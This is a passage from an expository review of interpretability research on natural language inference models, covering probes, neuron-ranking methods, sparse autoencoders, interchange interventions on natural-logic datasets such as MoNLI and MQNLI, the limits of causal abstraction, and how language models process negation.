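| Length difference | "and true is true" five times at the end of the premise | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Numerical reasoning | numbers, and often "more than" or "less than" | 0.99 | 0.96 |
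| Antonyms | always labelled contradiction | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| Four kinds of misspelled or swapped words | no fixed phrase | 0.56 to 0.69 | 0.47 to 0.59 |

The probes do best when a fixed phrase or an obvious topic identifies the category, and much worse when the only cue is scattered spelling mistakes. A probe can reach an F1 near 1.00 on negation by detecting the phrase "false is not true", so that score is almost no evidence about whether the model understands negation.

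The antonym result is harder to dismiss, because these items have no added phrase and the two models differ so much. The decomposable attention model compares individual words across the sentences, which should help it with opposites. But all the antonym items are contradictions, and the activations come from just before the model chooses its label. If the decomposable attention model recognises these contradictions more often than the recurrent encoder does, its probe has an extra clue that isn't specific to antonyms. Adding antonym pairs with other labels would remove this clue.

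Liu and colleagues had found these weaknesses in a different way. They trained MultiNLI models, including the decomposable attention model, a little further on stress-test items. They reasoned that if a few examples remove a weakness, the original training data probably lacked something, but if the weakness persists, the model itself may be the cause.

- On word overlap and negation, 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap for ESIM, a recurrent model with attention, without harming its MultiNLI score. It could evidently learn very quickly to ignore the added phrase.
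- On spelling errors and length, further training hardly helped either model.
- On numerical reasoning, 100 examples closed the whole gap for ESIM, but its MultiNLI score fell.

A model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 examples. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules correctly label over 80% of the numerical items. For instance, 35% of the hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of these are neutral. Fiacco and colleagues knew of this criticism and used the stress tests as a starting point that better data could replace. The problem is smaller for the taggers, since "has a capital letter" is meant to be a surface property.

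### Why the pathways hardly match the probes

Even for these easy targets, the pathways correlate only weakly with the probes. The highest rank correlation is 0.29, for numerical items in the decomposable attention model. For antonyms, it is 0.19 in that model and 0.10 in the recurrent encoder. For the taggers, the highest is 0.23, for words in title case. Each figure is for the best-matching pathway in a model.

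Fiacco and colleagues suspect that the probed information is a by-product, and add that the entailment models may be "cheating". The stress-test phrases fit the by-product explanation, because a model did not need the phrase "false is not true" in training, so training gave it no pressure to form a group of neurons for that phrase. But a correlation can be low even when a model uses the property.

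If neuron A responds to both antonyms and sentence length, and neuron B responds only to length, a good probe for antonyms gives A a positive weight and B a negative one, because subtracting B cancels the effect of length. Principal component analysis gives both positive loadings on the same component, because they mostly vary together. The two rankings disagree even though the network has an antonym neuron and may rely on it. Principal components capture whatever varies most in the data, which may not be what affects the label.

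The low correlations show that the two methods divide up the network differently, but not which division, if either, matches how the model computes. Xin and colleagues changed the activity of single neurons and observed the effect on the label, but Fiacco and colleagues did not do this for pathways. Turning contradictions into entailments by changing the antonym pathway's activity would be much stronger evidence than any correlation between weights.

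### Do methods for ranking neurons agree?

The overlap score, Xin and colleagues' sensitivity measure and the weights of a probe can each produce a list of the neurons most important for a property. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) checked whether such lists agree by applying six methods to BERT, RoBERTa and a multilingual version of RoBERTa. They tested parts of speech, word meanings and types of phrase, but not entity types or entailment.

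Nobody has a list of the correct neurons to check a method's selection against. Researchers often train a new classifier on the selected neurons alone and check its accuracy, but Fan and colleagues show that this test is too easy. A classifier trained on 100 random neurons from BERT identified parts of speech with 92% accuracy, compared with 95% to 98% for neurons selected by the four methods in this comparison. They therefore measured how much the methods agree, assuming that a neuron is more likely to matter if several methods select it.

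| Methods compared on BERT | Share of top neurons in common |
|---|---|
| Difference in average activation, and probe with mixed penalty | up to 66% |
| Probe with mixed penalty, and probe that favours few neurons | up to 64% |
| Difference in average activation, and overlap score | at most 30% |
| Probe that spreads its weights, and any other method | at most 29% |
| Random choice, and any method | under 3% |

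Fan and colleagues report agreement of over 60% in their abstract, but only the best-matching pairs of methods agree that closely. The overlap score, which they adapted from Mu and Andreas, agreed only moderately with the other methods. Fan and colleagues suspect that it selects neurons that are often active, whatever the property, which is the same problem as with neuron 473. A method that models the activations as a bell curve agreed with hardly any of the others.

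The method that agrees most consistently with the others subtracts a neuron's average activation on other words from its average on words with the property. Xin and colleagues did nearly the same, but also multiplied by the output weight. Agreement is only limited evidence of correctness. Fan and colleagues note that a better method could look worse because several similar methods agree with each other, and all of the methods could miss a property that the network spreads thinly over hundreds of neurons. A claim that a particular neuron handles place names, for example, is safer if it still holds under a different ranking method and after an intervention.

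### Neurons or learned features?

The disagreements would matter less if single neurons were the wrong thing to rank. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, as did 31% of the 128 neurons that Mu and Andreas inspected in the image network. So since 2023 many researchers have studied learned features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A transcoder learns to imitate one layer's computation using a few features at a time.

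Evidence suggests that such features are easier to understand than neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) examined both in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. A second model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote explanations of 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then used those explanations to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the features. In a sample that people checked by hand, the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

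However, high scores of this type may not mean much. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) trained autoencoders while keeping either the features' directions or their activation patterns random. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On artificial data with known features, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while reproducing about 71% of the variance. The comparison with random baselines weakens the case for abandoning neurons in favor of autoencoder features, though it doesn't make neurons more interpretable.

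In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons and features by their effect on behaviour. They looked for the smallest set of units in Llama 3.1 8B that makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". To test a set of neurons, they fixed every other neuron at its average activation and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results, similar to what sparse autoencoder features achieve.

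Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse partly because they used a layer's output vector, which already mixes the contributions of all the neurons. Using the neurons' own activations made the sets about 100 times smaller. A better attribution method closed the rest of the gap.

In another experiment, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. For Dallas, the researchers found neurons for Texas, for saying a capital and for saying "Austin". Turning down a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of 50 such questions. But Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete set of neurons is too large for a person to interpret easily.

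In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that between 58% and 83% of transcoder feature activity in the late layers of Gemma 3 models came from features that closely match a single neuron, both in what they respond to and in what they write to the output. When the researchers trained a second transcoder from a different random start, most of the features that reappeared were of this type. A model that kept only its most active neurons, with a small learned correction, also matched the original model's predictions more closely than a model with transcoders did.

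The strongest activations of neurons were about as easy to interpret as those of features, but across their full range of activations, neurons responded to more unrelated contexts than features did. This may matter for the formulas of Mu and Andreas, who counted any activation above zero. Scoring only the strongest activations might give simpler and better-fitting descriptions, although their network is of a very different kind. Across 1,500 common two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase 76% of the time, while the best neuron almost never was.

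Many names are two-word phrases, such as "Hong Kong", so learned features may be better than neurons for finding where a model recognises a particular name. For broader categories, such as "location", neurons are a reasonable place to start because they need no extra training and are part of the model itself. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents all the features that only a transcoder finds. A feature for "Hong Kong" would therefore still need to reappear in a second training run and to change the model's output when a researcher alters it.

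## Do trained entailment models compute with word relations and negation?

The neurons that Mu and Andreas described mostly respond to single words such as "nobody". Many inferences depend instead on how two words relate and on the sentence around them. Natural logic describes these inferences precisely enough for researchers to check whether a network computes them the same way internally.

### Natural logic as an algorithm

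Every rose is a flower, so "She is holding a rose" entails "She is holding a flower". The reverse doesn't hold, because the flower could be a tulip. Negation reverses the direction of entailment. "She is not holding a flower" entails "She is not holding a rose", but somebody who isn't holding a rose may still be holding a tulip.

A context is upward monotone if replacing a word in it with a more general one gives an entailed sentence, and downward monotone if replacing a word with a more specific one does. "Not", "no" and "never" create downward monotone contexts. So does "every" for the noun that follows it, since "Every flower needs water" entails "Every rose needs water". Two downward monotone contexts cancel out when one is inside the other, so "She never goes out without a rose" entails "She never goes out without a flower".

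For sentence pairs that differ in one noun, with at most one "not" that applies to that noun, the theory fits into a short algorithm:

1. Set the word relation to "forward" if the hypothesis has the more general noun, and to "reverse" if it has the more specific one.
2. Set negation to "yes" if the sentences contain "not", and otherwise to "no".
3. If negation is "yes", reverse the word relation.
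4. Answer "entailment" if the result is "forward" and "neutral" if it is "reverse".

| Premise noun and hypothesis noun | Word relation | Label without "not" | Label with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| rose, flower | forward | entailment | neutral |
| flower, rose | reverse | neutral | entailment |

Neither variable predicts the label by itself. The algorithm also works only on a narrow range of sentences. For example, "A man who is not smiling is holding a rose" entails the same sentence with "flower" in place of "rose", but the algorithm would detect the "not" and output "neutral".

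A network could fill in this table correctly without following the algorithm. It might memorise a label for each pair of nouns, once with "not" and once without, and never work out which noun is more general. If the network does follow the algorithm, it stores the word relation somewhere and combines it with negation in a later step. Changing only the stored relation should then flip the label, whether or not the sentences contain "not".

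### One interchange intervention, step by step

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) tested this hypothesis on BERT in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. Suppose BERT stores the word relation in the third-layer vector at the hypothesis noun. The pairs below use nouns from one of the paper's illustrations.

| | Premise | Hypothesis | Word relation | Negation | Label |
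|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The girl is not climbing trees. | The girl is not climbing elms. | reverse | yes | entailment |
| Source | The boy is walking pugs. | The boy is walking dogs. | forward | no | entailment |

1. Run BERT on the source pair and record the third-layer vector at "dogs".
2. Run BERT on the base pair, but replace the third-layer vector at "elms" with the recorded one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and note the label.
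4. Make the same change in the algorithm. Negation stays at "yes", as in the base pair, and the word relation becomes "forward", as in the source pair. Negation reverses it, so the algorithm outputs "neutral".
5. Compare the two. If BERT's answer also changes from "entailment" to "neutral", BERT and the algorithm match for these inputs.

Both pairs start with the label "entailment", so a vector that carried only the source's label would leave BERT's answer unchanged. But a match could also occur if the vector held only the identity of the word "dogs", because BERT would then be comparing "not climbing trees" with "not climbing dogs", and that is neutral too.

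Swapping the two source sentences distinguishes these explanations. The source relation becomes "reverse", as in the base pair, so the algorithm still answers "entailment". A vector that held only the word "pugs" would still lead to "neutral". The evidence must therefore come from many swaps, including some that should leave the answer unchanged.

### BERT on the MoNLI dataset

Geiger and colleagues built the Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI) dataset by taking SNLI sentences and replacing a noun with a more general or more specific one from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Each replacement produced two examples, one with the original sentence as the premise and one with the new sentence. For example, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", but the reverse pair is neutral.

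MoNLI has 2,678 pairs, 1,202 of which contain "not", and the two labels are equally common. All the replacement nouns occur in the SNLI training data, so unfamiliar words can't explain the errors of a model trained on SNLI.

The researchers first tested four models trained on SNLI, then trained them further on some of the negated pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | SNLI | MoNLI without "not" | MoNLI with "not" | SNLI after further training | MoNLI with "not" after further training |
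|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 78.9 | 64.6 | 22.9 | 65.9 | 95.5 |
| BiLSTM | 81.6 | 73.2 | 37.9 | 74.6 | 93.5 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 86.6 | 39.4 | 56.9 | 96.2 |
| BERT | 90.8 | 94.4 | 2.2 | 90.5 | 90.0 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so BERT's 2.2% means it almost always gave the answer that would have been right without the "not". Only 38 of SNLI's training examples have negation in both sentences, so training on SNLI does little to discourage this. Adding MultiNLI, which has about 18,000 such examples, made almost no difference, although those examples may not require this type of inference.

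In the further training, the training and test pairs shared none of the nouns that the researchers had swapped. The models trained on words such as "person", "instrument" and "food", and the test used words such as "dog", "building" and "ball". Memorising noun pairs would not have helped, yet all four models reached at least 90%. BERT needed its pretraining to do this. When trained on the negated pairs without SNLI, it scored 96.7% with its pretrained weights but 62.3% when it started from random weights. The pretrained vectors presumably contain the information that a dog is an animal.

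High scores on the negated test pairs are still weak evidence for the algorithm. All of the added training pairs contained "not", so a model could pass by reversing its answers on every pair, negated or not. ESIM and the bag-of-words model dropped sharply on SNLI, which would fit that explanation. BERT's SNLI score hardly changed, so it probably learned something more specific, and the researchers chose to examine it more closely.

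The study considered 36 places where BERT might store the word relation: the vectors in each of its 12 layers at the premise noun, at the hypothesis noun and at the special marker whose final vector gives the label. Linear probes could read the word relation everywhere except at the marker in the first two layers, and the label everywhere except at the marker in the first four. Because this information was available almost everywhere, the probes could not identify where BERT uses it.

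After trial swaps at all 36 places, the researchers chose to focus on the hypothesis noun in the third layer. They ran about seven million interchange interventions there, one for every combination of base and source. They looked for groups of examples in which every swap between two members matched the algorithm. A vector with no influence would pass this test if all members had the same word relation, so each group had to include swaps that changed the label.

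The search found separate groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, which together make up about 9% of MoNLI. Within these groups, the third-layer vector behaves like the word relation in the algorithm. The word "partially" in the paper's title refers to this limited match. If each swap had a 50% chance of matching, a group of more than 20 would have been extremely unlikely. But that comparison treats the swaps as independent, and examples with similar nouns probably succeed or fail together. The largest group contains only 13 of MoNLI's 69 more specific nouns.

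The true extent could be larger. Geiger and colleagues point out that BERT may store the relation in different places for different sentences, that swapping a whole vector may be too crude, and that their search was not exhaustive. BERT might instead handle the other 91% differently.

### Quantifiers and whole trees of relations

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, turned the procedure into a general method. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if its variables can be matched to places in the network so that, for every base and source,

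algorithm(base, variable ← source) = network(base, place ← source).

The arrow means that the variable, or the vector at that place, takes the value it had on the source input. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then the third. With 1, 2, 3 as the base and 4, 5, 6 as the source, the swap changes the intermediate sum from 3 to 9, and the algorithm outputs 9 + 3 = 12. The inputs' own totals are 6 and 15, so a network that also outputs 12 after the corresponding swap is unlikely to have copied a finished answer. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

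They applied the method to MQNLI (Multiply Quantified NLI), a dataset of sentences that a program generates from templates. Its sentences combine quantifiers, negation, adjectives and adverbs:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Every baker eats no bread. | No angry baker eats no bread. | contradiction |
| Every silly professor sells not every book. | Every silly professor sells not every chair. | neutral |
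| Not every sad baker fairly admits not every odd idea. | Some baker does not admit no idea. | entailment |

The negations in the last pair cancel out, so the premise means that some sad baker fairly admits every odd idea. This entails the hypothesis, which means that some baker admits some idea.

A natural-logic program assigns the labels by working up a tree. It compares the two adjectives and the two nouns, combines the results into a relation between the noun phrases, does the same for the verb phrases, and then applies negation and the quantifiers. Each branch of the tree has an intermediate result that a network might also compute.

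In the hardest version of the dataset, the training examples contain only the minimum that a simple symbolic model would need to solve the test. BERT scored 88.5% on the test and a BiLSTM scored 46.3%, although both had learned the training examples almost perfectly. BERT without pretraining scored about 49%. Even a network the researchers built around the same tree scored only 80.2%.

Geiger and colleagues used interchange interventions to test simplified versions of the tree. They conclude that BERT "partially realizes" the tree's causal structure and that the BiLSTM does not. "Partially" here means that the match covers only some examples and only some parts of the algorithm. A match with a simplified tree is evidence only for the intermediate results in that tree, and BERT may compute the rest differently.

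The contrast with the BiLSTM shows that the method doesn't find this structure in every network. The comparison would be more informative if the two models had been equally accurate. The BiLSTM gets more than half of the test wrong, so it can hardly be following the correct algorithm and is an easy case to rule out.

### Wanted and unwanted effects in NLI-XY

Researchers can also test for natural logic by changing the input sentences instead of the network. This gives less information about the network's internal steps but makes comparing many models practical. *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models* (Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) uses this method with NLI-XY, a dataset that combines sentence contexts with pairs of nouns or noun phrases. For instance, inserting "sugar" and "brown sugar" into the context "I do not have any ___" produces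 an entailment, because "I do not have any sugar" entails "I do not have any brown sugar".

The correct label depends only on whether the context is upward or downward monotone and on the relation between the two terms. Everything else about the wording is irrelevant. The researchers therefore made four sets of changes:

| What changes | Before | After | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
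| Context, with different monotonicity | You can't live without fruit / strawberries. | All fruit / strawberries study English. | yes |
| Context, with the same monotonicity | He has no interest in seafood / oysters. | I don't want to argue about this in front of seafood / oysters. | no |
| Word pair, with a different relation | There's a cat on the pc / machine. | There's a cat on the tree / fruit tree. | yes |
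| Word pair, with the same relation | There are no students / first-year students yet. | There are no people / women yet. | no |

The slash separates the premise's term from the hypothesis's term. Each set contains 14,000 to 26,000 changes, and the effect is the share that alter the model's answer. It should be close to 1 where the answer ought to change and close to 0 where it ought to stay the same.

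The gap between the two effects is better evidence than the "wanted" effect alone that a model uses the relation between words. Replacing a word pair with one that has a different relation also changes the words, so a model that reacts only to the words would show a wanted effect too. But that model would change its answer about as often when the new pair has the same relation.

The table shows the effects for word pairs and the researchers' ranking for contexts. The researchers merged "neutral" and "contradiction" to compare models with different labels. HELP is a small dataset for training models in natural logic.

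| Model and training data | MultiNLI accuracy | Wanted effect, word pairs | Unwanted effect, word pairs | Response to relevant context changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 62.0% | 0.350 | 0.341 | middle |
| BERT, SNLI and HELP | 62.7% | 0.361 | 0.332 | middle |
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI | 94.1% | 0.613 | 0.343 | lowest |
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI and HELP | 66.8% | 0.754 | 0.276 | highest |
| BART, MultiNLI | 94.0% | 0.618 | 0.342 | low |
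| BART, MultiNLI and HELP | 80.2% | 0.766 | 0.268 | highest |
| RoBERTa, four NLI datasets | 93.6% | 0.682 | 0.294 | lowest |
| InfoBERT, three NLI datasets | 94.3% | 0.674 | 0.291 | low |

The models with the best benchmark scores are the worst at responding to relevant changes of context. InfoBERT led the public ranking for ANLI in January 2023, but it tended to keep its answer when a new context should have reversed it. RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI changed its answer slightly less often when the context's monotonicity changed than when the monotonicity stayed the same. Rozanova and colleagues attribute this difference to sampling.

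The same RoBERTa models rank highest for ignoring irrelevant changes of context, but a model that makes little use of context will ignore relevant and irrelevant changes alike. In *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models*, an earlier version of the study, Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2023) suggest that such models answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis has the more general word, whatever the context. BERT's 2.2% on the negated MoNLI pairs fits this pattern.

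Training on HELP made RoBERTa and BART respond better to both contexts and word relations. More data doesn't explain this, because RoBERTa trained on four large datasets remained among the least responsive to context. But training on HELP also cut RoBERTa's MultiNLI accuracy by 27 points. Rozanova and colleagues say that discouraging shortcuts may lower benchmark scores. The model may also have lost some of its general ability, and the experiment can't separate these causes. A large drop isn't inevitable, since BERT learned about negation in the MoNLI experiments with almost no loss on SNLI.

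The BERT results may be unreliable. This version scored only 76.6% on SNLI with two labels, although the BERT in the MoNLI study scored 90.8% with three. Rozanova and colleagues warn that published models number their labels differently and that they could have mixed some up despite their checks. A mix-up would affect the model's accuracy and its comparison with other models. If it only swapped two labels that the study kept separate, it would not affect how often the model changes its answer.

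### Can any network match any algorithm?

Changing the input sentences doesn't show what happens inside the model, so the argument that it uses a particular algorithm depends on interchange interventions, which replace a vector inside the model with the one computed for a different input. Replacing a whole vector also replaces everything else it contains, so later researchers have tried to swap only the relevant part.

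Suppose two neurons have activations a and b, and the network stores the word relation in their sum and something unrelated in their difference. The base activations are (3, 1), with a sum of 4 and a difference of 2. The source activations are (−2, 0), with a sum of −2 and a difference of −2. Swapping either neuron alone would change both the sum and the difference. Combining the source's sum with the base's difference gives (0, −2), which changes only the relation.

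Distributed alignment search learns such combinations from examples. It trains a map φ that converts each activation vector h into new coordinates and can convert them back. An intervention replaces some of the coordinates:

h_new = φ⁻¹(coordinates of φ(h_base), with the chosen ones taken from φ(h_source)).

Training adjusts φ so that the network's outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. The original method allows only rotations, a restricted type of linear map, so each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old activations. The definition of causal abstraction has no such restriction.

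Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction any network matches any algorithm for the same task. Their proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different vectors, in every layer.
- In every layer, some vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each variable.
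- The network gives the right answers on the task.

The reason is roughly that each vector identifies its input. A sufficiently complex map can work like a lookup table. It finds the input that produced the vector, computes the value the algorithm would assign to the variable, and after the swap selects a vector that leads to the algorithm's output. The map then does the computing, so a perfect match is no evidence of how the network normally reaches its answer.

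Experiments suggest that this can happen in practice. In one task, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of items had the same relation (equal or unequal). With linear maps, the match became much worse in the third layer, as if the intermediate results were no longer available there. With non-linear maps, it was almost perfect in every layer. The most complex maps scored over 80% even on a network with random weights.

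Sutter and colleagues also used a name-completion task like the one in MIB, with an algorithm that has one variable for the order of the names. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to Pythia language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The maps were tested on inputs they had not trained on, so success on new examples of the same kind is not enough to show that a model uses the algorithm.

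The two studies by Geiger and colleagues swapped vectors without learning a map, so the theorem doesn't directly undermine their results. But choices made after seeing the results can also make a match easier to find. In the MoNLI study, the researchers chose the place in the network and then searched for the examples on which the match was perfect. A correct prediction about a new group of sentences, made before running the swaps, would be stronger evidence.

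### Linear maps and other safeguards

The most common reply is to allow only linear maps, because a weighted sum can do little of the task by itself. The Pythia results support this. With the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training, and they improved as the model got better at the task. An eight-layer non-linear map matched almost perfectly throughout, even before the model was trained.

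However, a linear map will miss information that a network stores non-linearly. Some small networks store information this way, including recurrent ones that learn to repeat sequences. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a variable with a causal role that a pretrained large language model represented non-linearly. If that continues to hold, using only linear maps is a minor limitation, but examples may be missing partly because researchers mostly search with linear maps.

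Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a rule that gives masculine subjects a singular verb and feminine subjects a plural one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". No English speaker follows this rule, so a language model should contain no mechanism for it.

Yet a linear map can create a link between gender and number that the network lacks. Suppose one activation, g, is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman" and has no effect on the verb. Another activation, n, makes the verb singular when it is below zero and plural when it is above. Both nouns are singular, so n is −1 for each. Suppose the map's coordinates are g and v = n − 2g. For "man", v is −1 + 2 = 1. If an intervention replaces only g with its value for "woman" and keeps v, converting back gives n = v + 2g = 3, and the verb becomes plural.

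Sutter and colleagues use the term "parasite feature" for a feature that joins a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output. They found one for the gender rule in Pythia 1B, using a rotation followed by a more flexible linear map on two coordinates. They also proved that, under stricter assumptions, rotations alone can produce them.

Their other example, the carried 1 in addition, is more plausible. The methods in MIB had done poorly at locating it, but the slightly more flexible map appeared to succeed in Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers erased the two directions the map had found, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This small drop is strong evidence that the model hardly needed those directions, but the researchers caution that a model can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so it isn't proof.

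An entailment model could be vulnerable to the same mistake. Probes in the MoNLI study could decode the word relation almost everywhere in BERT, which means many directions separate the inputs. A learned map would only need to connect one of them to a direction that pushes the answer towards "entailment".

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three further safeguards: assigning separate parts of the network to separate variables, penalising maps that omit a real causal influence, and changing several variables at once. The last would suit MoNLI, where a researcher could take the word relation from one source input and negation from another, then check whether the network outputs the table's label for that combination. According to the paper, these measures reduce the problem but do not eliminate it.

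Another approach tests whether two networks work alike before deciding what either computes. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) makes many variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour, then compares the variants' internal vectors. Sun and Toneva tested this on networks that used six known methods to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Different sorting methods had an average similarity of 0.43, while sorting and counting methods had a similarity of 0.01 to each other. For NLI, such a comparison could show whether two models with equal scores on negated sentences reach their answers in similar ways, but not whether either uses natural logic.

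Erasing directions tests more directly whether an entailment model depends on a word-relation variable. A researcher who has found a candidate variable could remove its directions and measure accuracy on MoNLI again. If the model depends on the variable, accuracy should fall towards 50% on examples both with and without "not", and by much more than after removing the same number of random directions.

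## Do general language models represent the inference or only its label?

The interchange interventions on BERT tested whether a model trained on entailment represents one step of natural logic. General language models learn entailment along with many other things, and they may not represent such steps. For example, "The engineer completed the project" contradicts both "The engineer did not complete the project" and "The engineer abandoned the project". A model might represent only that each pair is a contradiction, or it might also represent that the first contradiction comes from an added "not" and the second from a verb with the opposite meaning.

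### Six ways to change a hypothesis

*Is Inference Mediated by Distinct Semantic Structures in LLMs?* (Aljaafari, Valentino and Freitas, 2026) uses 1,800 pairs of NLI examples written by a language model to separate these possibilities, with 300 pairs for each of six semantic operations. Both examples in a pair have the same premise. The original hypothesis follows from the premise, and the second hypothesis changes the original by a single operation. In the table, the premise is "The company hired three new engineers last month" and the original hypothesis is "The company hired new engineers".

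| Operation | Changed hypothesis | Intended label |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The company did not hire new engineers. | contradiction |
| Antonymy | The company fired new engineers. | contradiction |
| Quantification | The company hired no new engineers. | contradiction |
| Abstraction (a more general term) | The company hired new staff. | neutral |
| Specification (a more specific term) | The company hired new software engineers. | neutral |
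| Co-hyponymy (another term from the same category) | The company hired new designers. | neutral |

The label for abstraction looks wrong. A company that hired engineers hired staff, so the label should still be entailment. The language model checked its own examples, and a program then checked only their format. Wrong labels matter less for identifying the operation than for the steering experiments below, which count changes to the intended label.

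The researchers studied four open-weight models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-3-mini and Gemma 3 4B. They found a subspace for each operation as follows:

1. Run the model on both examples in a pair, record the vectors at the last position of the input, and subtract: Δ = h(changed) − h(original).
2. Stack the 300 differences for one operation into a matrix, one per row, and subtract their average from each row.
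3. Apply singular value decomposition. After step 2, this amounts to the principal component analysis that Fiacco and colleagues used to find pathways, and it ranks directions by how much the rows vary along them.
4. Keep the first four directions, which together define the operation's subspace.

Subtracting the original run removes much of what the two examples share, such as their topic. Step 2 also removes the shift common to all examples of an operation, so the subspace describes how the operation's effect varies across examples.

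A simple classifier then predicted the operation from the differences projected onto these subspaces. In the best layer for each model and component type, its accuracy was 84.8% to 99.9%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Random subspaces of the same size gave much lower accuracy.

Part of this success could come from the labels, because a given operation always leads to the same label. Aljaafari and colleagues therefore trained separate classifiers on operations that share a label. Accuracy averaged 53.9% for the three contradiction operations and 65.5% for the three neutral ones, compared with 33.3% for guessing, so the activations contain more than the label. But these scores are hard to reconcile with the main result, because a classifier that can tell all six operations apart should be at least as good at telling three of them apart.

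Wording could explain another part of the classifier's accuracy. In Qwen2.5-3B, the classifier reached 95.9% accuracy at the second of 36 layers, although evidence for the correct label rises sharply only in the last quarter of the network. At such an early layer, the classifier is more likely to be detecting words such as "not" than a completed inference. Negation and abstraction also made the typical hypothesis about two words longer, while antonymy, specification and co-hyponymy left its length unchanged.

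### Overlapping subspaces and steering

To measure how far a subspace belongs to one operation, Aljaafari and colleagues calculated

selectivity = (average squared length of the operation's own differences within its subspace) / (the same average for the other operations' differences).

If these averages are 12 and 8, the selectivity is 1.5. A value of 1 means that the subspace captures other operations' effects just as well as its own. Selectivity averaged 2.13 for abstraction and 1.03 for negation, so the negation subspace is hardly specific to negation.

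When subspaces overlap, moving the model's state along one operation's direction also moves it along another's. Suppose specification has the direction (1, 0) and antonymy has (0.6, 0.8). Moving the state 10 units along the first also moves it 6 units along the second.

The researchers tested the effect of such movements by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations while it processes an input. They tried both the average difference for an operation and the first direction from its decomposition. In Phi-3, the average negation direction changed 96% of answers on unaltered pairs to "contradiction", and the decomposition's direction changed 56%. For antonymy in Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 100% and 0%. Steering Gemma had almost no effect, although its subspaces were the most selective. These rates are for the best layer and strength, and weaker steering had much smaller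 effects.

A direction that represented only the label "contradiction" would also produce such changes, so the researchers applied directions from one operation to examples of another. Averaged over the models, the largest effect came from the specification direction, which changed answers on antonymy examples 11.2 percentage points more often than a random direction of equal length did. Most other combinations had little effect, but in Qwen2.5-3B, 20 of the 30 had effects above 7 points.

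Operations that share a label did not interfere with one another reliably more than operations with different labels. This is evidence against a single "contradiction" direction causing all the interference, but it doesn't show that the models use a separate representation of each operation to reach the label.

### How models process "not"

Two studies traced negation in more detail, using sentence completion and questions instead of NLI. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, compared negated prompts, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", with the same prompts without the negation. Six open-weight models preferred the correct continuation for 92% to 97% of the positive prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Yet adding the negation shifted the models' preference in the right direction for at least 95% of the prompt pairs, so negation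 does affect their predictions, but often too weakly to change the answer.

The researchers attribute many of the errors to attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that copy information between positions. They disabled heads by letting them attend only to the current position and a meaningless marker at the start of the text. Disabling all heads from a suitable later layer onwards raised accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral 7B. Some of these heads evidently promote words associated with the negated term, such as "frog" after "not an amphibian".

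Earlier layers contribute more than later ones. In Llama, information about "not" reaches the position of the negated phrase by about the fourth layer. Attention around layer 14 then carries information about the whole phrase to the end of the prompt. Disabling this attention sharply lowers accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues considered two accounts of what this attention does. In the first, suppression, the model lowers the scores of words related to the term being negated. In the second, construction, it represents the negated phrase as a whole, so that "not gas" promotes "solid". They converted the attention outputs directly into word scores and had another language model judge the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring words in each of several layers. Words that fit the whole negated phrase were among the highest in over 80% of examples, and words related to the original term were among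 the lowest in just over 30%.

They conclude that models do both, with construction playing the larger part. But the comparison may favour construction because many more words fit "not in Asia" than are closely related to Asia.

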